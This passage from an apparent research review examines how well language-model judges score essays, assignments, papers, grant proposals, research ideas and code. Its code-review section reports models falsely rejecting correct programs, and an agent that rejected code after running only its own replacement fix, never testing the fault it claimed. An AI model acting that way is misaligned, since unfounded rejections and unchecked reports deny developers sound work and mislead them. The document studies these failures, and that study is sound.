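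Anchor essays, which already have trusted human scores, can be used to correct for the judges' severity. Without correction, the judges' typical error on the Brazilian essays was 191 points. Subtracting the average difference between the judges' scores and the human scores, estimated from ten anchors, cut the error to 167, and using 100 anchors cut it to 160. Also stretching the scores to match the spread of the human scores brought it to 154. Matching the whole distribution of human scores only reduced the error to 178, because the method fitted quirks of the anchors.

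Most of the error remained because corrections like these cannot remove disagreements about particular essays. Sunkavalli added the tests of remedies after registering the hypotheses, so those tests are exploratory.

### What changes when a model is updated

A new version of a model can mark very differently from the old one. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored the Brazilian essays 133 points lower than Sonnet 4.5, and Amazon's Nova 2 Lite scored them 125 points higher than Nova Lite. The other three updates moved scores by 19 to 71 points. If a school switched from Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6, its students' scores would drop by about three-quarters of a standard deviation even if their writing hadn't changed.

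Sunkavalli also wrongly predicted that such shifts would leave weighted kappa unchanged, so that ordinary agreement checks would miss them. Kappa changed in four of the five updates, but correlations with the human scores changed by at most 0.03, so the updates affected the marks far more than the ranking of the essays.

Scoring the same 20 anchor essays with both versions would detect four of the five shifts at least 86% of the time. Detecting the smallest shift, 19 points, would take about 100 essays. All the models ran on one hosting platform, so some of the shifts could come from changes in how the platform ran them.

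### University assignments

Corsi, Abo-Tabik and colleagues (2026), in *Machine–human agreement in marking undergraduate assignments*, tested GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash on 761 real psychology assignments from three British universities. They tried 27 prompts on a fifth of the assignments, then tested each model with its most accurate prompt on the rest.

The highest rank correlation between a model's scores and the official marks was 0.67 at Cambridge, 0.46 at Nottingham and 0.43 at Manchester Metropolitan. Earlier studies of comparable marking found correlations of 0.47 to 0.93 between human markers, so the Cambridge result is within the human range and the other two are just below it. GPT-5.4 ordered the essays best at Cambridge but worst at the other two universities, so a test at Cambridge alone would have been a poor guide to how well it ordered essays elsewhere.

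When two assignments differed by ten official marks, the models' scores differed by only 2.5 to 3 marks on average. The models over-marked work below 50 by nearly 12 marks and under-marked first-class work (70 and above) by about the same amount. Each assignment had only one official mark, so regression to the mean also inflates these figures.

Marks in the low 60s were much more accurate, but this is weak evidence of good judgement, because giving every assignment 61 would also be accurate in that range. *Quality-Conditioned Agreement in Automated Short Answer Scoring* (2026) tested how well models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, checked short answers against ten yes-or-no criteria. Agreement got worse on answers of middling quality.

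*Can GenAI be trained to mimic human markers of extended written assignments* (2026) found the same compression. It tested two versions of ChatGPT on 50 bioscience essays, according to Times Higher Education's *AI tends to mark students’ essays higher than humans* (2026). ChatGPT's marks were generally higher than the human ones, whereas all three models in the psychology study marked too low on average.

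Corsi and colleagues averaged the three models' scores, but the average was no more accurate than the best single model at each university. All three models missed in the same direction on 63% of assignments, compared with the 19% expected if their errors had been independent. Corsi and colleagues see this as a shared bias, though some of it may come from errors in the official marks. If a lecturer marks an assignment too harshly, three accurate models will all seem to score it too high.

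### Systems that come close to human markers

Several 2026 results are much better. In *Creating and Evaluating K-12 GenAI Assessment Graders Through Context Engineering* (2026), Tian, Liu and colleagues gave models the official rubric and sample answers for questions from Massachusetts state tests. For reading comprehension and analysis in English, Claude Sonnet 4 reached a weighted kappa of 0.89 with the official scores and GPT-5 reached 0.79. For written expression, the figures were 0.76 and 0.50. GPT-5 did best in mathematics, at 0.95, close to the agreement between the state's human raters.

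The English figures come from only 113 to 128 responses per model, and only about seven responses per question. If the sample covered the scale more evenly than an ordinary class would, kappa would be higher than in normal use. Even so, Sonnet 4 clearly separated strong analysis from weak in this material.

New Zealand's qualifications authority uses a model to mark a national writing assessment, training it on human marks and retraining it after each round. *NZQA Automated Text Scoring (ATS) review* (Dong and Darr, 2026) compared the model's scores on 32,406 responses with those of human markers who could not see the model's scores. On a scale of 0 to 16, the model's total scores correlated with the human totals at 0.89, weighted kappa was 0.87, and 84.5% of the model's scores were within one point of the human total. The model showed almost no tendency to mark harshly.

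The authority had chosen these responses because they were harder to mark or close to a cutoff, which should lower agreement. But it also added responses with very low or very high scores, which widens the range and raises the correlation. It's hard to say which effect is larger.

*Automated Essay Scoring and Language Certification* (2026) found that automated systems outperformed human raters on every measure in French language certification, even though the comparison favoured the humans in the main set of essays, where each rater's score typically made up half of the final score. But on essays the raters disagreed on, the systems still relied on linguistic features, while the humans seemed to use other information too.

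Models have also done well at pairwise judging, in which they choose the better of two pieces. No More Marking, a company that runs writing assessments for schools, tried this method after finding that models made baffling errors when they marked pieces one at a time. Its *AI is uncannily good at judging writing* describes an assessment of about 70,000 pieces from 177 British secondary schools, in which the AI agreed with 83% of 133,983 teacher decisions. The company says teachers typically agree with each other about as often. Schools Week's *Using AI to judge writing could revolutionise assessment* reports that in an earlier trial the AI agreed with 81% of 3,640 decisions, compared with 87% agreement between teachers in a previous assessment.

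No More Marking, which sells this service, reports that half of the disagreements involved pieces no more than 15 points apart on a scale of roughly 300 to 700. This evidence is weaker than it seems, because most schools let the AI make 90% of the judgments behind that scale. The scale therefore doesn't independently measure how serious the disagreements were. The 83% agreement figure doesn't have this problem, because it compares the AI's choices directly with teachers' choices.

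We don't know why these systems do better than the judges in Sunkavalli's study. Local training, sample answers and pairwise comparison could all help. Better reference scores could too, since trained raters marked the Massachusetts tests, while it is unclear who marked the Brazilian essays. The studies differ in all of these respects at once, so they can't show which matters most.

### What the scores reward

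A model's scores can reliably separate essays by something other than the quality a teacher cares about. Corsi and colleagues measured 33 features of each assignment, such as vocabulary, sentence structure and length. Together with the university, these features explained 38.5% of the variation in the models' average marks but only 11.1% of the variation in the human marks. Averaging three models accounts for a little of this gap, but the same factors still explained at least 32% of the variation in each model's own marks. Greater sentence complexity raised the models' marks but had no detectable effect on the human marks.

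Polished form can hide weak substance in specialist writing as well. *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025) tested models on the Polish exam for members of the national appeal chamber for public procurement. GPT-4.1's written judgment could look professional to non-experts, but the examiners gave it 37 out of 100. When another model graded the work, its results differed substantially from the examiners'.

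People can produce the same effect when their rubric gives enough weight to form. In *When LLM Essays Outscore Student Essays*, Park and Han (2026) had three Korean language and literature students score 30 school-level essays on a 100-point rubric with 16 criteria. Students wrote six of the essays and language models wrote 24. The model essays averaged 71.8 points and the student essays 53.4. Two criteria, spelling norms and suitable register, accounted for 8.2 points of the 18.4-point gap.

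Readers gave the model essays the maximum in every rating for spelling and in 70 of the 72 ratings for register, so these criteria could hardly separate one model essay from another. Student essays had the highest or joint-highest average for natural phrasing and both creativity criteria, but the readers agreed poorly on all three. The sample is small, the readers had helped write the rubric after learning which earlier essays came from models, and the study tests human readers rather than model judges. A judge tested against these ratings could match the total score well by assessing spelling and register, yet miss the qualities that distinguish the most original essays.

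### When examiners disagree

In *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners*, Akarajaradwong, Lertprasertphakorn and colleagues (2026) had 26 models and three examiners grade the same 15 answers from a mock Thai bar exam, using the same official marking rules and reference answers. They measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance agreement. Alpha was 0.77 among three leading models and 0.36 among the three examiners.

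This doesn't mean the models were better judges, because almost all the difference came from one of the three questions. On the other two, both groups had an alpha of 0.75. On the third, three answers reached the right conclusion without citing the decisive section of the law. The marking rules did not cover this case. One examiner gave these answers 1, 1 and 2 out of 10, and the other two gave them 6 to 8.

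Of the 26 models, 22 averaged at least 5 on the three answers, closer to the two lenient examiners. None consistently agreed with the strict examiner. GPT-5.4 Nano came closest, giving two of the answers 1 and 0.5 but the third 5.5. With only 15 answers the figures are rough, but they show that a panel of models can agree closely without representing the view of every qualified examiner. The same answer could therefore get a very different mark from a model than from a strict examiner.

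In an extreme case of compression from the same study, Claude Haiku 4.5 used only two scores, 3.5 and 7.5, for all 15 answers, so 51 of the 105 possible pairs were tied. Its written justifications were still coherent legal analyses.

### Finding the few bad texts

Sometimes the task is to find a few bad texts among many acceptable ones. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Failures at Automating the Identification of Poor Quality Outputs*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2025) tested this with computer-written news summaries that three developers of summarisation systems had rated from 1 to 5. They counted a rating of 3 or below as poor. The language models used as judges included GPT-4, Claude Sonnet and Llama 3 70B, which are much older than the models above.

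| Quality | Summaries that were poor | Poor summaries GPT-4 caught | GPT-4's warnings that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coherence | 40.9% | 48% | 79% |
| Consistency with the article | 9.6% | 71% | 65% |
| Fluency | 7.1% | 43% | 52% |
| Relevance | 21.1% | 69% | 44% |

Overall accuracy would hide these misses. In 1,000 summaries, about 71 would have poor fluency. GPT-4 would catch about 31 of them, miss 40 and wrongly flag 28 others. It would be right 93% of the time, about the same as a judge that called every summary fluent.

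Paid crowdworkers did even worse than GPT-4. Combining GPT-4, Claude and Llama helped a little. On a measure that balances catching poor summaries against raising false alarms, where 1 is perfect, the combination scored 0.72 for consistency and 0.49 for fluency, while the best single model scored 0.69 and 0.47. A panel of three weaker models often did worse than its best member.

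## Do model reviews separate strong papers and proposals from weak ones?

All twelve of Sunkavalli's judges ranked essays better than chance, but models can do worse on research papers. In *Do LLMs Favor LLMs?*, Sharma, Joachims and Dean (2026) had GPT-4o review 540 papers from ICLR 2025 and rate them from 1 to 10. Almost all its ratings fell between 6 and 7, whether human reviewers thought the paper was weak or strong.

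Sharma and colleagues chose GPT-4o, an old model, over GPT-5 because GPT-5's training data probably included the real reviews of these papers.

### A held-out review as the measure of quality

Sharma and colleagues labeled each paper's quality with the rating from one randomly chosen human review. They then looked only at the ratings in the other reviews. Otherwise, the human reviewers would have had an unfair advantage, because their own ratings would have been part of the label.

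A single review is noisy, but the noise affects human and model ratings alike, so comparing them is still fair. The other human reviewers' ratings rose with the held-out rating, while GPT-4o's hardly did.

Compressed scores like these can look like favouritism towards model-written text. GPT-4o scored ordinary papers 1.62 points higher than human reviewers did, and papers with a lot of model-written text 2.25 points higher. Compression alone could produce a similar gap, because human reviewers at ICLR gave the two groups averages of 5.12 and 4.15. A judge that gave every paper 6.5 would exceed those averages by 1.38 and 2.35 points. Among accepted papers, which human reviewers rated about equally in both groups, the extra margin for papers with a lot of model-written text disappeared.

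Many human reviewers also use models. Sharma and colleagues estimate from word frequencies that about 27% of reviews at the latest ICLR they studied contained substantial model-written text. The ratings in these reviews still rose with paper quality. They were 0.4 to 0.5 points higher than other human ratings for the weakest papers and about the same for better ones. They matched the final decision 73.8% of the time, compared with 77.7% for other reviews. Some of these reviewers may have chosen the rating themselves and used a model only for the wording, so the results don't show that a person and a model judge well together.

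GPT-4o was too lenient as a reviewer, but it was too severe when it read the human reviews of a paper and recommended a decision. It recommended accepting 44 of 230 papers. The conference had accepted all 44, along with 63 others that GPT-4o turned down. GPT-4o separated strong papers from weak ones better in this role than as a reviewer, but it had the human ratings to work from.

### Newer models

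*When Your Reviewer is an LLM* (Zhu, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) tested GPT-5-mini on 1,441 papers from ICLR and NeurIPS, another machine learning conference. Its average rating was 6.86, compared with 5.70 from human reviewers. Of 500 rejected ICLR papers, the model gave 479 a rating that Zhu and colleagues counted as good enough for acceptance.

That last figure mostly reflects GPT-5-mini's leniency. Zhu and colleagues set the cutoff at 5 because nearly all accepted papers had human ratings at least that high, but the model rarely rated anything below 5. Its ratings did rise with human ratings, but slowly, from about 6.0 for papers that human reviewers rated 3.5 on average to about 7.2 for papers they rated 7.5. A higher cutoff might have caught many more of the weak papers.

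The instructions also affected how often papers tied. When the prompt included an example paper for each rating, two papers picked at random had about a 38% chance of getting the same rating. Without the examples, the chance was 53%. Telling the model to be a tough evaluator raised it to 56%, because 73% of papers then got a 6.

Some models rate papers more harshly than others, as they do with essays. *LLM-as-a-Reviewer* (Li, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) compared twelve models with human reviewers on 898 papers. On the ICLR 2025 papers, GPT-5.4's ratings averaged 0.54 points below the human ratings, and Llama 3.3 70B's averaged 1.81 points above. These averages don't show which model is better at telling strong papers from weak ones.

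In *How Closely Do LLM Reviews Align with Human Peer Review?*, Camelo-Guerrero and Diaz-Rodriguez (2026) tested whether GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 could separate strong papers from weak ones. They used 300 papers submitted to ICLR 2026. The conference had rejected 100 of them, accepted 100 as posters and chosen 100 for talks. It chose only 224 of about 13,700 submissions for talks. They matched each talk with a poster and a rejected paper on a similar topic, which made it harder for a model to do well by favouring certain subjects. The models had no web access, and their training data ended before the submission period.

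| Reviewer | Median rating, rejected | Median rating, posters | Median rating, talks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 4 | 6 | 6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 | 6 | 6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6 | 8 | 8 |
| Human average | 4 | 5.33 | 6.5 |

All three models gave accepted papers higher ratings than rejected ones, by more than chance would explain. None of them separated posters from talks, although the human ratings did. The models could give a conference some help with a first sift, but these results don't suggest that they could choose its best papers.

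The comparison favours the human reviewers. Their figure is an average of several reviews, so it can fall between the steps of the scale, while each model gave a single rating of 0, 2, 4, 6, 8 or 10. The organisers also had the human ratings when they chose the talks, so the reviewers influenced the categories. A fairer comparison would average several ratings from each model and set the result against one held-out human review.

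*LLM-REVAL* (Li, Gu and colleagues, 2025) reports how often models correctly predicted whether papers were accepted, whereas significance tests show only that a difference exists. Its updated version covers models from 2026. The models reviewed 50 accepted and 50 rejected ICLR papers, and an average score of 6 or more counted as a prediction of acceptance. GPT-5.5 was right 80% of the time, Gemini 3.1 Pro 78% and DeepSeek V4 Pro 66%, compared with 50% for guessing.

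These papers were easier to separate than usual because the accepted ones had human scores of 6 to 9 and the rejected ones 1 to 4. Rejected papers in the same study's main sample averaged 4.68, so a typical one would have scored too high to be included in this test. Accuracy would probably be lower on ordinary submissions.

### When every paper in the test is good

In *A Multi-Task Evaluation of LLMs' Processing of Academic Text Input*, Li, Qin and Liu Sheng (2025) asked two early versions of Google's Gemini Pro to rate 246 articles from three top information systems journals. The models saw only the introductions and conclusions. The ratings averaged 8.3 out of 10, with a standard deviation of 0.50, and ranged from 6.0 to 9.6. They conclude that such scoring is prone to distinguishing poorly between papers. However, the similar scores are hard to interpret because the articles may have been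 similar in quality.

The scores don't establish whether model reviews can separate strong papers from weak ones. Every article had already passed peer review at a leading journal. At one of the journals, regular articles took an average of 836 days from submission to acceptance, which leaves plenty of time to fix weaknesses. The articles may deserve their high and similar ratings.

Without independent quality ratings, Li, Qin and Liu Sheng had to assume how good the articles really were. They then calculated the smallest true difference that would show up in scores given to one decimal place:

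smallest visible difference = 0.1 × (true average − true minimum) / (8.3 − 6.0)

They considered true averages between 8 and 9 and true minimums between 5 and 7. An average of 9 and a minimum of 5 imply the most compression. Even then, the model could register a difference of 0.1 × 4/2.3 = 0.17 points, which would be excellent discrimination. But the formula assumes that the model's scores rise in a perfect straight line with quality, so it can't test whether they do. Testing that would require some rejected manuscripts or independent ratings of the published ones.

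The same study's results from pairwise judging are more worrying. The model compared each pair of articles twice, with the order reversed the second time. Li, Qin and Liu Sheng estimate that it made errors in 22% to 41% of comparisons, depending on the group of articles, based on how far the results were from a consistent ranking. If errors are random, as they assume, a 41% error rate means that the two answers would contradict each other for 48% of pairs, compared with 50% for coin tosses.

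Even this estimated error rate measures consistency more than accuracy, because a judge that always chose the longer article would have a rate of zero. Some contradictions are also understandable if the articles were nearly equal in quality.

### Higher scores for papers written by models

A good judge also has to rank papers correctly when they come from different kinds of author. Li, Gu and colleagues collected 100 human-written ICLR papers and used a system built on DeepSeek models to write papers on the same topics. Running real experiments would have cost too much, so they had the system make up plausible results, with improvements no larger than those in the matching human paper.

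| Model reviewer | Average score, human papers | Average score, model papers | Accepted, human papers | Accepted, model papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 5.44 | 5.77 | 47% | 56% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 5.69 | 5.86 | 49% | 71% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 5.65 | 5.79 | 47% | 71% |

The differences in average score were small, but many scores were close to the cutoff of 6. With DeepSeek as the reviewer, average scores differed by only 0.17 points, while acceptance rates differed by 22 percentage points.

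Compression explained the apparent favouritism in Sharma and colleagues' data, but it can't explain this result, because compressing scores doesn't rank weaker papers above stronger ones. Either the model-written papers were better, or the reviewers rewarded something other than quality.

Li, Gu and colleagues took the 15 pairs in which the model reviewers most favoured the model-written paper over the human-written one. Two people with graduate training in computer science judged each pair without knowing who had written which paper. They preferred the human-written paper in 56.7% of judgments and the model-written one in 33.3%, and called the rest ties.

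With two judgments per pair, that is 17 votes to 10 in favor of the human papers, with 3 ties. If the annotators had shared the models' preferences, most votes would have gone the other way, so this is reasonable evidence of a mismatch. It is much weaker evidence that the human papers were better, because 27 coin tosses would split at least this unevenly about a quarter of the time. The 15 pairs were also the most extreme cases, so we can't tell from them how people would have judged the rest.

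A reviewer who judges a paper from its text may have no way to discover that the results were invented and the experiments never took place. The reviewer may then give the paper a high score for describing the research plausibly.

Li, Gu and colleagues also had a model reword 40% of the text in human-written papers while keeping the content, to hold quality roughly constant. The papers' average score rose from 5.69 to 5.94. Clearer wording may deserve a slightly higher score, but this increase is larger than the score gap between human-written and model-written papers for two of the three reviewers.

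Subject matter had an even larger effect. Papers about the risks or failures of AI models scored lower than papers proposing new methods, even when human reviewers had rated the two equally. The gap was 0.48 points with GPT-5.5 and Gemini and 0.31 with DeepSeek.

Scores also rose by 0.26 to 0.43 points when a model revised low-scoring papers in response to the reviews. Part of this gain may reflect real improvement, since annotators found that the revisions had dealt with 81 of the 174 criticisms that rewriting could address. Regression to the mean probably also explains some of the gain, because the papers were chosen for their low scores.

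### Grant proposals

In Thelwall and colleagues' UK study of grant applications, the best model, Gemma 3 27B, had a rank correlation of 0.26 with the reviewers' average scores.

This is slightly higher than the correlation of 0.24 between two individual reviewers, but an average of several reviews is easier to predict than a single one. A fairer comparison is how well Gemma and a human each agree with one other expert. The percentages below use the bell-curve formula from the essay section to estimate how often each would put a pair of proposals in the same order as that expert. Guessing would give 50%.

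| Compared with | Gemma 3 27B | Another human in the same role |
|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | 0.19 (56%) | 0.24 (58%) |
| One panel member | 0.14 (55%) | 0.38 (62%) |

Gemma does nearly as well as a second reviewer, but the reviewers do not do much better than chance. After correcting for noise in the reviews, as in the earlier section on statistics, Gemma's estimated correlation with the reviewers' shared view of a proposal is 0.38, compared with 0.49 for a single human reviewer.

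Gemma falls further behind the panel members, who score the shortlisted proposals. The narrow range of quality on a shortlist can't fully explain this, because the panel members agreed with each other about the same proposals. But they saw the reviewers' scores and comments before scoring, which probably brought their own scores closer together. Gemma wasn't given the reviews, and it received only two sections of each proposal, even though its instructions also covered the team, the budget and ethics.

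Thelwall and colleagues suggest that such scores could help a funder find the weakest proposals for quick rejection. The Spanish funder la Caixa already uses language models this way, with people checking the results. With a correlation of 0.26, those checks are essential. If a funder rejected the 10% of proposals with the lowest Gemma scores, roughly a third of them would be in the upper half of the reviewers' ranking (again assuming bell curves), compared with half under random rejection.

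Results from Sweden are similar. In *Can Large Language Models Evaluate Grant Proposal Quality?*, Thelwall and colleagues had models score medical fellowship applications from the 1990s. The models' average rank correlation with the experts was 0.22. Their correlation with each other was higher, at 0.34, so they seem to share some scoring tendencies that the experts don't have. Gemma had the highest correlation with the experts, 0.33, when given only titles and summaries. That is a little over half the correlation between human reviewers. With the full text, Gemma's correlation fell to 0.24. The drop may be chance, since there were only 142 applications, but there is no sign that the full text helped.

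Proposals may be easier to judge in a narrower field. Thelwall and colleagues cite a study of applications to use a physics facility, in which correlations with expert scores ranged from 0.2 to 0.8, depending on the year and the model. The UK funder allowed only models that could run offline in a secure system, so the strongest commercial models might do better than Gemma.

### Predicting which research idea will work

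Some research ideas can be labeled strong or weak by their results instead of by opinion. In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) showed models descriptions of two methods from the same AI paper and asked which would perform better. The correct answer was the method that won on most of the paper's benchmarks, and each paper had to have at least three. Every test pair included an idea published after the training data cutoff of GPT-4.1, the main model.

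| Predictor | Pairs | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 without special training | 1,585 | 51.9% |
| GPT-4.1 trained on 6,000 earlier pairs | 1,585 | 77.0% |
| The trained system, on pairs that experts also judged | 45 | 64.4% |
| Majority vote of five experts | 45 | 48.9% |
| Best expert on each topic | 45 | 60.0% |

Wen and colleagues describe the untrained models, which included OpenAI's o3, as no better than guessing, but an accuracy of 51.9% could reflect some ability, depending on how often the model changed its answer when the order of a pair was reversed. Each model saw every pair in both orders, and contradictory answers counted as wrong. Guessing separately each time would therefore score 25% on average, while making one guess per pair and repeating it in both orders would score 50%.

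The trained system's 77% is well above chance on either basis. It reached that accuracy by training on past results, just as the essay-marking system in New Zealand learned from local marks. Training GPT-4.1 on its own written reasoning about the pairs did not help and left accuracy at 48%. The older GPT-3.5 reached only 53.7% after training on the same pairs, so the result also depends on the model.

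The comparison with experts is less convincing. The system got 29 of the 45 pairs right, and the experts' majority vote got 22. The experts don't seem to have had much shared insight. Individual experts agreed with their group's majority 75% of the time, but five people tossing coins would do so 69% of the time. Beating the experts is a low standard, even though the five together spent about 45 minutes on each pair.

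A model could also do well by picking the newer idea, because authors usually report that their new method beats older ones. Wen and colleagues therefore checked the pairs in which the older idea had won, and the system did about as well on them. Adding the names of famous laboratories to the losing ideas did not mislead the system much, but it was slightly biased towards ideas with longer descriptions.

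*Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) extends this approach to much smaller models, which learn from results on public leaderboards. The aim is to shortlist ideas before anyone tests them. Wen and colleagues' most relevant result for that purpose comes from 35 unpublished ideas that other researchers had already tested, including some generated by an AI system. Their trained system's accuracy on these ideas was 63.6%, well below its 77% on published work.

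## Do model assessments separate good code from bad code?

When a model disagrees with an essay marker or a peer reviewer, it is often unclear who is wrong. Code is a clearer test because people can run it to check whether it works. For example, a function that finds the greatest common divisor of two numbers should return 7 for 35 and 21. A collection of such checks, called a test suite, can sort thousands of programs into correct and buggy ones with little effort.

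### What the tests miss

A test suite checks only the inputs it includes. *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (Farrag, 2026) repeated an earlier study, *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (Jin and Chen, 2026), after auditing its programs. For one of the earlier study's three collections, the released code defined the tests but never ran them, so all 533 supposedly correct programs passed, as did 252 buggy ones.

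Farrag reran the programs against the strongest public tests and kept 424 as correct. Later checks showed that 79 of these, nearly one in five, still failed on some valid input, although 29 of the 79 failed only at extreme numeric values.

Tests can also be too strict. OpenAI points out that developers often write tests for one specific change, so the tests can fail a different but equally valid solution.

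### Picking the correct program from a pair

*CodeJudgeBench* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gave 26 model judges 5,352 pairs of answers to programming tasks. One answer in each pair was correct, and the judges had to pick it without running the code. Guessing would score 50%. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored highest, averaging 82%, while models that did not reason at length before answering scored below 60%. Newer models have since replaced the leading models tested.

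Swapping the order of the two answers changed some judges' accuracy by up to 14%. Removing comments from the code lowered average accuracy only from 70.3% to 69.3%. Accuracy also depended heavily on which model wrote the code. One judge, QwQ-32B, was right on 88% of pairs written by Claude 3.7 Sonnet but only 66% of those written by Gemini 2.5 Pro. Gemini's mistakes may be harder to spot, but authorship can also bias a judge. In Crupi, Tufano and colleagues' *On the Effectiveness of LLM-as-a-judge for Code Generation and Summarization* (2025), all eight judges underrated the correctness of human-written code.

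When Jiang and colleagues instead asked QwQ-32B to score each program separately from 1 to 5, it scored the correct program higher in 46% of pairs, lower in 7%, and the same as the incorrect one in 47%. With ties counted as half correct, its accuracy was 69%, compared with about 76% when it saw both programs together.

### Accuracy when most code is correct

A code reviewer usually sees one program and has to accept or reject it. The reviewer can err by passing a buggy program (false acceptance) or failing a correct one (false rejection). How much each error affects overall accuracy depends on the share of programs that are buggy.

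Suppose a lenient judge accepts every correct program and 90% of the buggy ones, while a strict judge accepts 80% of the correct programs and none of the buggy ones.

| Judge | Accuracy with 10 buggy programs in 100 | Accuracy with 50 buggy programs in 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts everything | 90% | 50% |
| Lenient | 91% | 55% |
| Strict | 82% | 90% |

The lenient judge seems better when most code is correct, although it catches only one bug in ten. Youden's J is 0.1 for the lenient judge and 0.8 for the strict one, regardless of how much of the code is buggy.

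If 10 of 100 programs are buggy, though, the strict judge rejects 28 programs, 18 of which are correct. A developer who keeps investigating false alarms may start to ignore the real ones.

### Current models reject too much more often than they accept too much

Farrag asked six current models, including GPT-6 Luna and Claude Haiku 5.5, to judge 1,036 short Python and Java programs without running them. Farrag used one prompt to request only a verdict and another to request an explanation and a fix as well.

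| Prompt and labels | False rejection | False acceptance |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict only, labels from tests | 10.6% | 1.0% |
| Explanation and fix, labels from tests | 16.0% | 0.8% |
| Verdict only, corrected labels | 3.7% | 1.0% |
| Explanation and fix, corrected labels | 5.9% | 0.8% |

The corrected labels account for the defects that Farrag found later. Many of the apparent false rejections were right, because the "correct" program had a bug. But Farrag looked for defects mainly in programs that a model had rejected, so bugs in programs that every model accepted could easily have gone unnoticed. Both error rates are probably somewhat higher than the corrected figures.

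Even with the corrected labels, many rejections would be wrong when bugs are rare. If 10 programs in 100 are buggy, models asked for an explanation and a fix would reject 9.9 buggy programs and 5.3 correct ones, so about a third of their rejections would be wrong. If only 2 in 100 are buggy, nearly three-quarters would be wrong.

The models' fixes passed the tests in 93% of the reviews that correctly rejected a buggy program. When a model rejected a program that still counted as correct after the label checks, 29% of its fixes broke the program or did not run.

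Newer models seem to reject fewer programs labelled correct. With the original programs and scoring, Jin and Chen's five older models rejected an average of 60.7% of these programs when asked for an explanation and a fix, and Farrag's six newer models rejected 20.3%. Some settings also changed between the studies, so better models may not explain the whole drop. Claude Opus 5.5, which Farrag tested separately, rejected 3.8% of the audited programs labelled correct, compared with 18.6% for the smaller Haiku 5.5.

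Letting a model run code did not prevent false rejections. Farrag gave 300 programs to a coding agent based on GPT-6.2 Astra, one of the strongest public models. The agent accepted none of the 157 buggy programs but rejected 26 of the 143 labelled correct. It used commands in 171 reviews. In 168 of those, it replaced the program with its own fix and ran only the fix, so it never tested whether the original program had the fault it reported.

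### The same pattern in hardware code

*RTLReviewBench* (Mahmud, 2026) tested twelve models on code that describes computer circuits. It used 114 pairs of correct and buggy modules, checked by simulation, and showed each model one module at a time.

| Model | False rejection | False acceptance |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 1.8% | 3.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 5.3% | 0.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 28.9% | 3.5% |
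| GPT-4.1 | 58.8% | 1.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 41.2% | 26.3% |

Eleven of the twelve models missed at most 3.5% of the bugs, but for some of them this is weak evidence that they can tell good code from bad. GPT-4.1 caught nearly every bug partly because it rejected most of the code. Mahmud also checked whether the models gave the right reason for rejecting a buggy module. Llama rejected 74% of the buggy modules but correctly explained the defect in only 41%.

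Most of the bugs came from real failures by code-writing models. On the same 42 designs, the twelve models together missed 28 of 504 real bugs but only 9 of 504 planted ones. Farrag's bugs were planted, so the false acceptance rate may be higher than 1% for bugs that arise naturally. Some of Farrag's programs come from a collection published in 2021, which the models may have seen in training.

Putting the reasoning before the verdict helped the weaker models. Mahmud's standard format asked for the verdict before the reason. In one case, Gemma 4 called a module correct and then explained why it was buggy. Asking for step-by-step reasoning before the verdict raised GPT-4.1's accuracy from 70% to 86%. Asking for the same reasoning after the verdict did not help the three models tested.

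Taking a majority vote over five answers from the same model didn't help either, because the five answers were identical for 93 to 94% of modules. A model that misapplies a rule of the language usually makes the same mistake in every answer.

### Finding defects in real projects

Short programs are much easier to judge than changes to a large project. In *Agentic Code Reasoning*, Ugare and Chandra (2026) asked Claude Opus 4.5, since superseded, whether two proposed fixes for the same bug would produce the same test results. The model could read the whole project but not run it. It was right on 78% of 170 difficult pairs, and on 89% when it had to fill in a template with evidence for each test. The accuracy figures imply that 100 of the pairs were equivalent, so always answering "equivalent" would have scored 59%.

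In a second test, the model judged 200 fixes, half of them correct, with 93% accuracy. A simple measure of text similarity reached 73%. But the model could see the correct solution and the relevant tests, while a reviewer of new code usually has no correct solution to compare it with.

Models do much worse when they have to find an unknown defect. In *CR-Bench-v2*, Pereira, Sinha and colleagues (2026) collected 174 pull requests (proposed changes to a shared project) that had each introduced a defect. They tested Gemini Code Assist, a commercial product, and eight review agents built on four models. The best agents, which used GPT-5.2 and GPT-5-mini, found about a third of the defects. Newer models might find more.

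Gemini Code Assist found only 8.1% of the known defects, even though model judges rated 78% of its comments as useful. A team that asked only whether the comments were useful would overlook how many defects the tool missed. Every pull request contained a defect, so the study can't show how often the agents raise false alarms on sound code.

Models seem to review small code changes much more accurately than large ones. *Bigger Isn't Always Better* (2026) tested five models using F1, a score from 0 to 1 that is high only if a reviewer finds most defects and raises few false alarms. F1 was 15 times lower for large changes than for small ones. It was also much lower on real pull requests (0.066) than on artificial defects (0.847).

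False alarms have already caused trouble for software projects. *Refute-or-Promote* (2026) reports that the project behind curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, stopped paying for reports of security flaws after AI-generated submissions pushed the share of confirmed reports below 5%. In the paper's own work, more than 80 model agents, including some assigned to argue against the finding, unanimously endorsed a supposed flaw in the encryption software OpenSSL, but a single test showed that it did not exist.

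### Passing tests and being fit to merge

Code can pass every test and still be a poor addition to a project. In *Introducing FrontierCode*, Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026) describe a task that required adding a function for printing warnings and using it throughout the project. For multi-line warnings, Claude Opus 4.8 used the function for the first line and printed the rest directly. The output was the same, but if someone later changed where the function sends warnings, only the first line would go to the new destination. Their benchmark treats this as a reason to reject the code.

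METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, measured how often such problems matter. Four maintainers, the developers who decide what enters a project, reviewed 296 changes written by models, most of which had passed the automated tests, and 47 changes written by people, which the projects had merged into their main code. The maintainers did not know whether a person or a model had written each change. They accepted only 68% of the human-written changes.

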